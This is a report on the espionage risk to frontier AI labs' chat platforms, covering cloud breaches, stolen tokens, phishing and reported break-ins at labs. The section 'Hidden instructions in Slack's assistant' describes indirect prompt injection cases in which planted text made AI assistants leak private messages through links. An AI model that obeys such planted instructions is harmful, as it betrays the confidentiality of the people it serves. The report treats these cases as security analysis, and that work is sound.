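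The evidence that AI was involved is circumstantial. The code contained many textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of language models. Google has high confidence in its conclusion and doesn't think the group used Gemini, Google's own model.

The kind of flaw matters more than who wrote the exploit. Most automated tools look for inputs that crash a program or reach a dangerous part of the code. This flaw was a logic error: the programmer had written an exception that contradicted the purpose of the login check. It caused no crash, so an ordinary tool would have missed it. Google says frontier models are good at spotting such contradictions because they can infer what the programmer intended, although they still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large business systems. Chat platforms depend on such rules to stop one customer from reading another's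 messages.

States are also experimenting with AI models. Google observed the North Korean group APT45 sending a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and test exploits for them. Other hackers tried giving a model a library of more than 85,000 past flaws from a Chinese bug-reporting site, so that it would read code more like an expert. Most of this work concerns flaws that suppliers already know about, but it still leaves customers less time to install fixes. Charrier and colleagues had already seen several Chinese groups begin exploiting flaws sooner after disclosure.

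Defenders can use the same kinds of AI tools as attackers. Google uses an AI agent called Big Sleep to find flaws and another called CodeMender to fix them. The supplier of a hosted service can run such agents on its complete source code, which attackers don't normally have, and install the fix on its own servers the same day. A lab that runs its own chat server relies on the supplier to find the flaw and on its own staff to install the fix before attackers work out the flaw from it.

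AI may also shorten the time that flaws stay secret. Ablon and Bogart found that few of the flaws in their data were rediscovered, and suggested that this was because exploit developers and public researchers looked for different things with different methods. If both groups now use similar models, they may find the same flaws more often. A stockpile of old zero-days would lose value faster, but an attacker could replace each one more easily. Nobody has yet measured the net effect, and Google's count for 2025 doesn't cover any change in 2026.

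### Microsoft's hosted mail, 2023

The closest known precedent for an attack on a shared chat supplier is the 2023 breach of Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a spy group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals around the world. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, although investigators identified only 13 compromised accounts there.

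The attack combined a stolen key with an unknown flaw. When a user signs in, Microsoft's identity system issues an access token signed with a secret cryptographic key, and the mail service checks the signature before opening the mailbox. The group had a signing key from 2016, so it could make its own tokens without knowing anyone's password. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the checking code made the mail service accept it for companies and government departments too. This gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

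The group could have read far more, but it chose 22 organisations, apparently for their intelligence value, from a customer base that covered much of the world's business. An intelligence service with similar access to a chat platform could choose to target just four or five AI labs, and having so few victims would make it less likely that any of them noticed.

The State Department, not Microsoft, found the intrusion. The first known access was on 15 May 2023, though it may have begun earlier, since standard logs went back only 30 days. On 15 June the department's security staff noticed something odd in its mail systems, and the next day an alert rule they had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The rule had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft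 supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence. Most of the other victims could not detect the intrusion themselves and depended on Microsoft to tell them.

Once someone had noticed the problem, Microsoft quickly changed its own systems and had shut the group out by late June. Customers didn't have to install anything. Microsoft then saw the group try to get back into the same mailboxes through phishing, which uses deceptive messages to trick people into giving up access.

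Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses but still didn't know how the group had obtained the key when the Board finished its review in March 2024. In September 2023 it had said the key probably leaked through a file recording a system crash, but it had found no such file containing the key and took six months to correct the statement. Microsoft had been due to retire the key in March 2021. The Board judged the intrusion preventable and found that other cloud suppliers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

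A lab can't assume that a large supplier keeps its most powerful keys safe. But the case doesn't show that a single zero-day is enough to break into a hosted service, because the flaw would have been useless to the group without the stolen key.

### SharePoint, 2025

Organisations that run software on their own servers can also share a flaw. SharePoint is Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, and customers can rent it as a hosted service or run it themselves. In July 2025, attackers broke into hundreds of customer-run SharePoint servers. The hosted version was not affected, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025).

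A contestant demonstrated the original attack on SharePoint at a hacking competition in Berlin in May 2025, and Microsoft issued fixes in July, according to Sophos' *SharePoint ToolShell vulnerabilities being exploited in the wild*. But attackers were soon using a new zero-day that the fixes did not stop. Cybersecurity Dive reported that researchers dated the earliest exploitation to 7 July, one day before Microsoft's first fixes.

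The Dutch company Eye Security discovered the campaign on the evening of 18 July, after noticing unusual activity on one customer's server. Eye Security's *SharePoint Under Siege* explains that the attackers had stolen cryptographic keys from the server, which could let them back in even after the customer installed the fix. The company then searched the internet for other victims and found over 400 compromised systems, under 2 percent of the more than 23,000 servers it scanned (Eye Security, *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation*, 2025).

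Infosecurity Magazine's *US Tops Hit List as 396 SharePoint Systems Compromised Globally* counts 396 systems belonging to at least 145 organisations in 41 countries. The true number is probably higher because, as Eye Security's Vaisha Bernard said in Pakistan Today's *Cyber campaign hits 400 firms using Microsoft SharePoint* (2025), many attacks left no traces that a scan could find. News reports often gave a less careful figure of 400 organisations. S&P Global reported that the victims included the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

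SecurityWeek reported that the earliest attacks seen by the security company SentinelOne were selective, hitting organisations that appeared to have strategic value or privileged access to others. Microsoft identified two Chinese state groups among the first attackers, one of which, Linen Typhoon, has concentrated on stealing intellectual property. A third group based in China used the flaw to install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until it pays. About 9 percent of the attacks worldwide hit suppliers of hosted software, so a customer without its own SharePoint server could still be exposed through a supplier's.

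Customers had to do most of the repair themselves. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) told those who couldn't turn on a particular malware-scanning feature to disconnect their public-facing servers until a fix was available. A lab that did this would have lost access to its document store for days, or to its chat if the flaw had been in the chat software. A server that employees could reach only through the lab's private network would have been much harder to attack.

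Each SharePoint break-in was smaller than the Exchange theft, because compromising one server didn't give the attackers access to the next. But they could automate the attack and repeat it hundreds of times, and every victim had to clean up separately. In both cases, someone monitoring a single customer's systems raised the alarm, about a month after the first known access to Exchange and 11 days after the first known SharePoint attack.

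### What sharing a supplier does to the odds

Labs would be safer in some ways, but not all, if they used different chat platforms. Suppose that five labs each have their own platform, and that a foreign intelligence service has a 20 percent chance of breaking into each one, independently of the others. The chance that it reads all five is 0.2 to the fifth power, or 0.03 percent, but the chance that it reads at least one is 1 minus 0.8 to the fifth power, or 67 percent.

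If all five labs use one platform with a 20 percent chance of compromise, and a break-in opens every workspace, an intelligence service has a 20 percent chance of reading all five and an 80 percent chance of reading none. The expected number of labs read is one, the same as if each lab used a separate platform with a 20 percent chance of compromise. Sharing a supplier makes breaches less frequent but much larger.

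The 20 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has a good estimate of the real figure. The table adds some other arrangements, and its last column gives the average number of pairs of labs, out of ten possible pairs, that the service could compare.

| Arrangement | Chance of compromise per platform | All five read | At least one read | Average labs read | Average pairs read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
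| One shared platform | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Four labs on one platform, one on another | 20% | 4% | 36% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Five separate platforms, equally strong | 20% | 0.03% | 67% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Five separate platforms, weaker | 30% | 0.2% | 83% | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Five separate platforms, half as strong | 40% | 1% | 92% | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The second row is probably closest to the present situation, with Google DeepMind as the only lab not using Slack, though the evidence on DeepMind, xAI and Meta is incomplete.

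Which arrangement is worse depends on what the foreign service wants. If the labs have discovered much the same things, the service gets most of the benefit from reading just one, and five separate platforms more than triple its chance of doing so. If it wants to compare the labs' results, the shared platform gives it, on average, five times as many pairs of labs to compare. A government should care more about the shared platform if it is worried about losing the whole American lead at once, and more about the least secure lab if it is worried about any leak at all.

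Each lab faces a 20 percent risk of having its messages read whether or not it shares a supplier with the others, so this calculation gives a lab no self-interested reason to stop sharing. It should leave only if another platform would be harder to break into, or if the presence of the other labs makes the shared platform a bigger target.

Small suppliers may well be easier to break into, because they can afford fewer security staff. If each separate platform has a 40 percent chance of compromise instead of 20, the expected number of labs whose messages are read doubles to two, and at least one lab is almost certain to be read. But the service would still read all five only 1 percent of the time. Each separate platform would need about a 72 percent chance of compromise for the service to be as likely to read all five labs as it is with the shared platform. For the chance of any lab being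 read to fall below 20 percent, each platform's chance of compromise would have to be below about 4.4 percent.

A shared platform may also attract more effort from attackers, because an intelligence service that can compromise five labs in one operation has reason to spend more on it. If this raised the chance of success from 20 to 30 percent, the expected number of compromised labs would rise from 1 to 1.5. The supplier could respond by spending more on defence, funded by several rich customers, but the Exchange case shows that a large supplier doesn't always do so.

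The calculation also assumes that separate platforms fail independently. That would not be true if five labs each ran a copy of the same chat software, because one zero-day would work against all five, as the SharePoint victims found. The labs would still be better off than on a shared hosted service if some kept the server off the public internet or installed the fix sooner. To get the full benefit of separation, they would need different software with few components in common, and probably different sign-in systems.

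## Ways in that need no unknown flaw

A state that holds a zero-day in a chat platform has good reason to save it, since each use risks the flaw being discovered and fixed. An employee's login is much cheaper and easier to replace, and an intruder who uses it can look much like the employee doing normal work. Intelligence services can also use any method that works for criminal groups.

The table lists four such ways in, each with a documented case. The last column gives the controls that best fit each case, though none is certain to work.

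| Way in | Case | What it could open | Control that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login or access token | Nikkei, 2025 | Employee accounts in one company's Slack | Accept logins only from devices the company manages |
| Connected app | Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Customer records at hundreds of companies, and a few mailboxes | Accept the app's token only from the app's own servers |
| AI assistant | Slack AI, 2024 (a demonstration) | Private messages that a colleague could read | Keep the assistant from sending data to outside addresses |
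| Deceived person | TA419, 2026 | The target's cloud account | Passkeys, which don't work on a fake login page |

### A stolen login at Nikkei

Nikkei, the Japanese media company that owns the Financial Times, found in September 2025 that an outsider had logged in to its Slack, and disclosed the breach on 4 November. A virus on an employee's computer had leaked Slack credentials, and Nikkei believes the intruder used them to log in to employee accounts, according to the company statement quoted in HRD's *Employee info compromised after Nikkei data breach*. The intruder may have obtained the names, email addresses and chat histories of 17,368 people registered on Slack. Nikkei changed passwords and said it had confirmed no leak of information about its sources or reporting.

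The figure of 17,368 is best read as an upper limit, because Nikkei hasn't said how many conversations the intruder opened, and MLex's *Japan's Nikkei flags unauthorized access to Slack, potential data leak* (2025) describes the data theft as unconfirmed. Antoniuk reports in *Japanese media giant Nikkei reports Slack breach exposing employee and partner records* that the company didn't comment on who was responsible or why. The case therefore shows that this way in works, but not that a state used it.

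Antoniuk puts Nikkei's staff at more than 3,000, so many of the people registered were presumably business partners or worked elsewhere in the group. Labs also work with contractors and suppliers, and each account holder adds another computer that a virus could infect. Suppose that 3,000 people each independently have a one in a thousand chance of being infected in a year. The chance that at least one of them is infected is 1 minus 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or 95 percent. The one in a thousand is a guess, but the calculation shows why a large lab can't rely on every employee being careful.

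Nikkei hasn't said what the virus took, so it is unclear which control would have stopped the intruder. If it took only a password, two-factor login would probably have kept the intruder out, because it requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. If it took an access token, the intruder could have got in without either the password or the second proof. In *A single infected device exposes media giant's Slack chats*, the Freedom of the Press Foundation recommends two-factor login but warns that it is not a complete defence against this kind of malware. It also recommends deleting old messages automatically, so that an intruder who gets in has less to read.

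A rule that only company-managed devices may log in would cover more of the possibilities. HRD calls the infected machine the employee's "personal computer", which could mean a privately owned machine or just a PC. If the employee owned it, the rule would have kept Slack credentials off it. If Nikkei owned it, the rule would still have stopped an attacker from using a stolen password on another machine. To block stolen tokens too, the platform would have to tie each token to the device that received it.

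### The Salesloft Drift tokens

A thief can also steal tokens from the maker of a connected app, without infecting or deceiving anyone at the app's customers. Organisations connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot for sales teams, to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and to other services. In August 2025 an intruder used Drift's tokens to export data from these organisations' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. More than 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to Austin Larsen of Google, cited by Cyber Jill in *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

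Salesloft says the intruder had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded code, added a guest user and looked around the company's systems. The intruder then got into Drift's servers on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens, according to the notice quoted in Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*. Google found no flaw in the core Salesforce platform, and Salesloft told customers that a weakness in Drift was not the cause, as SecurityWeek reported. Salesloft didn't explain how the intruder got into the GitHub account, so an unknown flaw at that first step remains possible, though nothing points to one.

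Larsen and colleagues think the intruder mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the data, the intruder searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data storage service Snowflake. The same kind of search would work on a stolen copy of a lab's chat. The intruder also deleted the records of the export jobs, but the victims' surviving logs could still show what had happened.

Neither company reported in its account that the intruder read Slack data. Google confirmed that the intruder stole data from Salesforce and, on 9 August, accessed email in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. However, on 28 August it advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. A customer that had connected Slack would therefore have had to check its own logs to rule out theft. Salesloft had earlier indicated that only customers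 who used the Salesforce connection were affected, which turned out to be too narrow.

In this case, one break-in at a small supplier exposed hundreds of organisations, about as many as a serious flaw in a shared platform might. If several labs let the same app read their channels, a thief who broke into the app's maker could read whatever each lab had allowed the app to read.

Google's list of 20 internet addresses linked to the thefts includes 18 exit points of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers, it would have refused those connections. The intruder had been inside Drift's cloud and might have worked from there instead, though Salesloft would then have had a better chance of noticing. Salesloft and Salesforce ended the Salesforce thefts by cancelling all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, 12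 days after the first known theft.

### Hidden instructions in Slack's assistant

An AI assistant in a workspace reads text written by many people. Language models can't reliably distinguish their developer's instructions from the material they are working on, so an attacker can plant instructions where the assistant will read them. This technique is known as indirect prompt injection.

*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, by the security company PromptArmor, demonstrated the technique in August 2024 on the assistant built into Slack. A message in a public channel caused the assistant to put text from another user's private channel into a link. When that user clicked the link, the text went to an outside server. The attacker needed an account in the workspace but no access to the private channel, and didn't have to know what it contained. PromptArmor's test extracted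 an API key, a code that lets one program use another.

The assistant followed its access rules. It searched only messages that the person asking was allowed to see, then passed the result to someone who wasn't. The victim would have had trouble tracing the leak, because the assistant's answer in that test cited only the victim's own channel and not the attacker's message.

An assistant that follows planted instructions makes a stolen login more valuable. An intruder using a new marketing employee's account, for example, could normally read only public channels and that employee's own conversations. Through the assistant, the intruder could also obtain messages from private research channels if a researcher asked it a suitable question and clicked.

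On 19 August 2024, five days after PromptArmor reported the issue, Slack called the evidence insufficient and replied that any member can search public channels, which was "intended behavior". This was true, but PromptArmor's complaint was about the private channel. PromptArmor published its findings the next day, and Slack then issued a fix. According to ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, Slack said the attack could work only "under very limited circumstances" and that it had no indication of unauthorised access to customer data.

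Slack says it now protects its AI features in several ways, including link filters, checks on the format of answers and measures "to reduce the risk of prompt injection". Administrators can choose which AI features employees may use, and on the more expensive plans they can limit those features to certain people. Link filters address the way text leaked in PromptArmor's demonstration. But Slack claims only to reduce the risk of injection and gives no figures for how often attacks still succeed.

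Slack also says that it runs other companies' models on infrastructure it controls and that customer data never leaves that infrastructure. If so, a rival lab that turns on Slack's built-in assistant is not sending its messages to Anthropic, which supplies the assistant's technology. The promise doesn't cover connected apps such as Claude.

The same weakness has kept appearing in other products. In January 2026 Willison described a case involving the email assistant Superhuman AI. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, instructions in one untrusted email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to an outside form. The attacker needed only an email address to write to, not an account at the victim's company. The company behind the assistant treated the report as urgent and fixed the problem.

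Chat platforms can also leak text without a click, because many of them automatically fetch posted links to show previews. If an assistant is tricked into posting a link that contains private text, fetching the preview may send that text out. Willison notes that apps that post to Slack can turn off previews for their own messages. Blocking the leak at this last step is more reliable than trying to recognise every hostile instruction, since there are endless ways to phrase one.

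### Why agents make this worse

In 2024 Slack's assistant mostly answered questions when asked. By 2026 suppliers were putting assistants in channels, where they follow the conversation and do work. Anthropic's Claude Tag is one example, and Slack Code moved AI coding agents from programmers' private windows into shared channels, according to UC Today's *Why Employers Want Your Slack DMs Where AI Can See Them*.

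An assistant in a busy channel reads much more text from outside the company. If a connected app copies bug reports from a public website into the channel, a stranger can write text that the assistant will read. PromptArmor raised a similar concern in 2024, when Slack AI had just begun to read uploaded documents. Hostile instructions could arrive in a PDF that an employee had downloaded, although PromptArmor hadn't tested this.

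An agent can also do more damage once misled. A search assistant can only give an answer, so the attacker in PromptArmor's demonstration had to wait for a user to ask a question and then click. An agent with its own access to code or files might fetch something nobody asked for and send it out through one of its tools. This is an inference from how such agents work. The Slack AI and Superhuman cases involved simpler assistants, and neither took place at a frontier lab.

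Some companies are also urging employees to post in public channels instead of direct messages so that AI agents can read more of the company's everyday discussion, according to UC Today, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. Wade Foster, chief executive of the software company Zapier, tracks how much of his leadership team's messaging is public. He was at 79 percent, his head of marketing was at 98 percent, and he considers 80 percent a realistic target for most leaders. Zapier also records internal meetings and puts the notes into Slack, where an intruder could read a written record of conversations that were once only spoken.

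Any member's login opens the public channels, so this policy helps a thief as much as it helps an agent. The earlier rough estimate for a lab of 3,000 people was 3.3 million messages a month. If 40 percent of those messages were in public channels, a thief with one stolen account could read 1.3 million of them, plus the employee's private conversations. At Foster's 80 percent, the figure would be 2.6 million. The thief would no longer need to choose an employee with unusually wide access.

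UC Today names no frontier lab among these employers, but labs have the same incentive because they build these agents and want them to work well. Salesforce defends the practice in the article, and it profits from the practice as Slack's owner. Mathijs De Vaan, a professor at Berkeley, warned in the same article that employees may stop being candid once they know software can read what they write. A spy would then find less, but colleagues would also learn less from each other.

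### Deceived and recruited people

Only one of the four cases, a phishing operation against AI policy experts, has been publicly linked to a state. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributes it to a China-aligned group that the security company calls TA419. In February 2026 the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and wrote to an analyst at an American think tank, asking for feedback on the military use of Claude. In July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office, and as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026).

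The first emails proposed plausible work, such as joining an advisory committee on AI policy, and contained no malicious links. Anyone who replied got a link to what looked like a shared folder, with a login window on top. The fake window passed whatever the victim typed to Microsoft's real login service, so the password and the one-time code both worked. The window was designed to capture the session token that Microsoft issues at the end of a login, which would have given the group access to the account.

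The group could have used that token to read the target's email and files, and probably Teams conversations if the target's employer used Teams. Proofpoint documented the group's attempts, and press accounts of its findings don't mention any successful break-in. Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* identified one target, Alex Engler, a former White House official. The email seemed slightly wrong to him, so he checked with others in the field and realised that the sender was an impostor.

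Proofpoint bases its attribution on the group's malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets, which match the interests of Chinese intelligence. China has long denied such operations. The campaign had fewer than ten targets, and Proofpoint thinks it reflects "an intelligence interest in U.S. policymaking rather than technology theft alone". It is therefore not evidence of an attack on a lab's chat, and the group needed no access to Anthropic to pose as one of its employees. But the group could as easily send the same email to a lab's own researchers, who often hear from strangers about papers, conferences and jobs.

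Criminals and spies from several countries use similar tricks. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) reports that emails imitating Anthropic's account warnings went to people at more than 2,000 organisations in April 2026 and collected logins and access tokens. It doesn't attribute the emails to a state. Paul Hastings' *Chinese Cyber Actors Impersonate House Committee Chair* describes Iranian hackers who pose as journalists or scholars, and North Koreans who pose as reporters, to deceive foreign policy experts.

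Proofpoint recommends passkeys, as ITPro reports in *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*. A passkey is a login key stored on the user's device that works only with the genuine site's address, so a fake page captures nothing an attacker can use. A passkey would have defeated TA419's login window even if the target had believed the email. Proofpoint also advises people to verify unexpected requests through another channel, which is roughly what Engler did.

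Passkeys protect the login but not a token that a virus copies from the device afterwards, which may be what happened at Nikkei. Attackers have also begun to use passkeys as a pretext for tricking people. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes how such attackers secure lasting access to their victims' accounts and then read their email and shared files. A lab that adopts passkeys therefore needs a strict check on anyone who asks to add or reset one.

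An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service passes all of these checks because their login and device are genuine. They can search the public channels, ask the assistant for a summary, and photograph the screen with a phone, which leaves no trace of copying on the lab's systems. Compartmentation limits what the employee can see, but a policy of posting in public channels weakens it.

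## What is known about state access to AI labs

No public source shows a foreign state reading a frontier lab's workplace chat. At least one outsider has read such chat, but nobody has publicly linked any intruder who reached a lab's messages to a state. The cases with a state link, including a former Google employee's conviction by a jury for stealing AI secrets for China, involve documents, speech or access to a model.

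| Case | What the person reached or sought | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Internal messages about the design of its models | None known |
| Google, arrest in March 2024 | Thousands of pages about its AI technology | Convicted of stealing for China |
| Anthropic, reported June 2026 | Use of its Mythos 5 model | Suspected China-linked group, unconfirmed |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Employees' ChatGPT accounts and internal code | None, security researchers |
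| OpenAI, September 2026 | Conversations in an executive meeting room | Alleged contact with a Saudi royal |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Business systems and, by the intruders' account, Slack messages | None, a security company |

### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of the design of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker didn't get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024, citing two unnamed people familiar with the incident. The article also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

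Reuters added to this account in November 2026, in a story that NDTV republished as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. The stolen details concerned GPT-4, and OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. That is only partly reassuring, because it means employees had discussed GPT-4's design where any colleague could read it. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The company says it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

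OpenAI's executives told employees about the break-in at a company meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, according to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*. They decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they didn't consider the incident a threat to national security. The company did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

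No public account explains how the executives reached that belief, how the hacker got in or how long the access lasted. Even a private hacker can sell what he finds to a government or work for one under contract. The FBI might have been able to compare the intruder's methods with those of known state groups, but it never had the chance. If the executives were right, one person acting alone got into a frontier lab's chat, and an intelligence service could presumably have done the same.

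Their decision was less unusual at the time than it looks now. In June 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times that it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned her company's latest technology.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, disagreed. He sent board members a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. The memo was titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to NDTV. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said he was dismissed for leaking other information, and he called the decision politically motivated. OpenAI denied dismissing him over his security concerns and said it disagreed with many of his later claims.

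### Other break-ins and thefts

The closest later case involves Cathedral, a months-old security startup that was taking part in Anthropic's programme to pay outsiders who find flaws in its systems. Cathedral's researchers tried for several days to break in and failed, then directed AI agents at business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. The agents found a way in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

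Cathedral says in its report that it accessed meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said nobody had reached its code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. The main evidence for the Slack claim is therefore Cathedral's own account.

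Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that Cathedral and Anthropic both have an interest in how serious the break-in looks. Cathedral sells AI-based security to the US government and to companies. Anthropic, which was preparing to list its shares, accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post. He thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

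Anthropic switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, according to Inc. Russia. This suggests that at least some of the flaws were new to the suppliers, which would make them zero-days. If so, the case is the closest public demonstration of outsiders reaching a lab's chat through a flaw unknown to the supplier. The suppliers' names aren't public, and nothing indicates that the flaw was in Slack. Anthropic says it has no sign that anyone else used these flaws, but its monitoring had flagged only "some of" Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it.

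Three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI in July 2026. They got into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there into internal systems, including the repository that holds most of the company's code. The break-in took less than 72 hours and less than $3,000 in AI charges, according to Infobae. Excluding the researchers' own pay, that cost is within the $10,000 budget of RAND's OC2 class of attacker, two classes below an ordinary state operation. OpenAI said the repository doesn't contain its model weights, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate, more tightly controlled repositories.

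The most recent case with a possible foreign link began on 30 September 2026, when OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, a Saudi national, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations but have not yet proved the charge. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data (Information Age, *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office*).

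A court filing alleges that the engineer often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to hire him for an AI startup in Saudi Arabia, NDTV reports. It also alleges that he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If this is true, he searched the lab's information much as an intruder in its chat would. But investigators haven't established whether anyone received recordings or directed him, according to PJ Media's *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026).

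The evidence of a link to a state is strongest in the Google case. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted the former employee, who was arrested in March 2024, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information on China's behalf. The case is good evidence that secrets have left a leading AI developer for China's benefit. But because an employee took the documents, it doesn't show whether China can read Google's chat from outside.

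The evidence in the Mythos 5 case is much weaker. In June 2026 the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's models, partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* treats the claim as unconfirmed. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that it was unclear which organisation had gained access, or how. Someone can also use a model without seeing any of the lab's internal messages.

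### Reported assessments of the labs' defences

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments put both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below RAND's security level 3. A lab at that level should be able to stop criminal groups and industrial spies, but not a standard operation by an intelligence agency. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and neither lab immediately answered its request for comment, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

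Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the paper on the record that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, adds that Anthropic had already called its measures insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques in its August risk report. The exact rating depends on unnamed sources, but Anthropic's own report supports the conclusion that a capable state could get into its systems.

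Anthropic told the Financial Times that protecting the most advanced models from states is a national security challenge. Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* reports that the company also said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened restrictions on development computers. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. Ynet notes that the Financial Times report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers stole either company's models.

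The assessments cover model weights, and neither lab has a published rating for its chat. Chat may well be less secure than the weights, since many more people and programs need access to it. The Cathedral and Hacktron cases also suggest that the labs' ordinary business systems were easier to enter than a level 3 rating implies.

An earlier Financial Times report of 24 November 2026 described how the labs are preparing for spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and lists other appointments. OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, its head of corporate security in August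 2025, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

These hires show that the labs take espionage seriously. A company might make them after discovering a spy, or because investors and officials expect it to. Anthropic's share-listing documents state that people seeking jobs under false identities have already targeted the company, and warn that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join. The published passage doesn't name a country or say whether any applicant succeeded, and some applicants may have been more interested in the salary than in stealing secrets.

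The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported in June that China-linked groups were behind more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology firms. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the report covers makers of hardware, chips and software as well as IT service companies, and doesn't name any targets. It supports the view that China is the most active state in the sector, but doesn't show whether any frontier lab was a victim. The percentage also depends on which intrusions CrowdStrike detected and could attribute, and the company sells protection against them. China has long denied carrying out such operations.

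The oldest of these assessments comes from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies. It interviewed insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs in coordination with the State Department. In The Washington Times (2024), its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, described lab employees working on their laptops in a nearby Starbucks. Gladstone wouldn't say which labs had which problems, to protect its sources, so outsiders can't check the findings or tell whether they apply to a particular lab. DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond. The State Department said that Gladstone's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views. The labs have changed their security a good deal since 2024.

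### Claims without published evidence

Edouard Harris, Gladstone's head of technology, told The Washington Times that what American labs develop "is just being stolen on a routine basis". He may have heard this from insiders, but the interview gives no example of a theft.

Situational Awareness quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that China was getting "nightly downloads of all American AI research and code". He introduced this as "my own assumption" and based it on how easy theft would be, reasoning that the labs' security was so poor that a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug devices into laptops. Andreessen now sits on the board of Cathedral, Inc. Russia reports, so he has a financial interest in companies worrying about break-ins.

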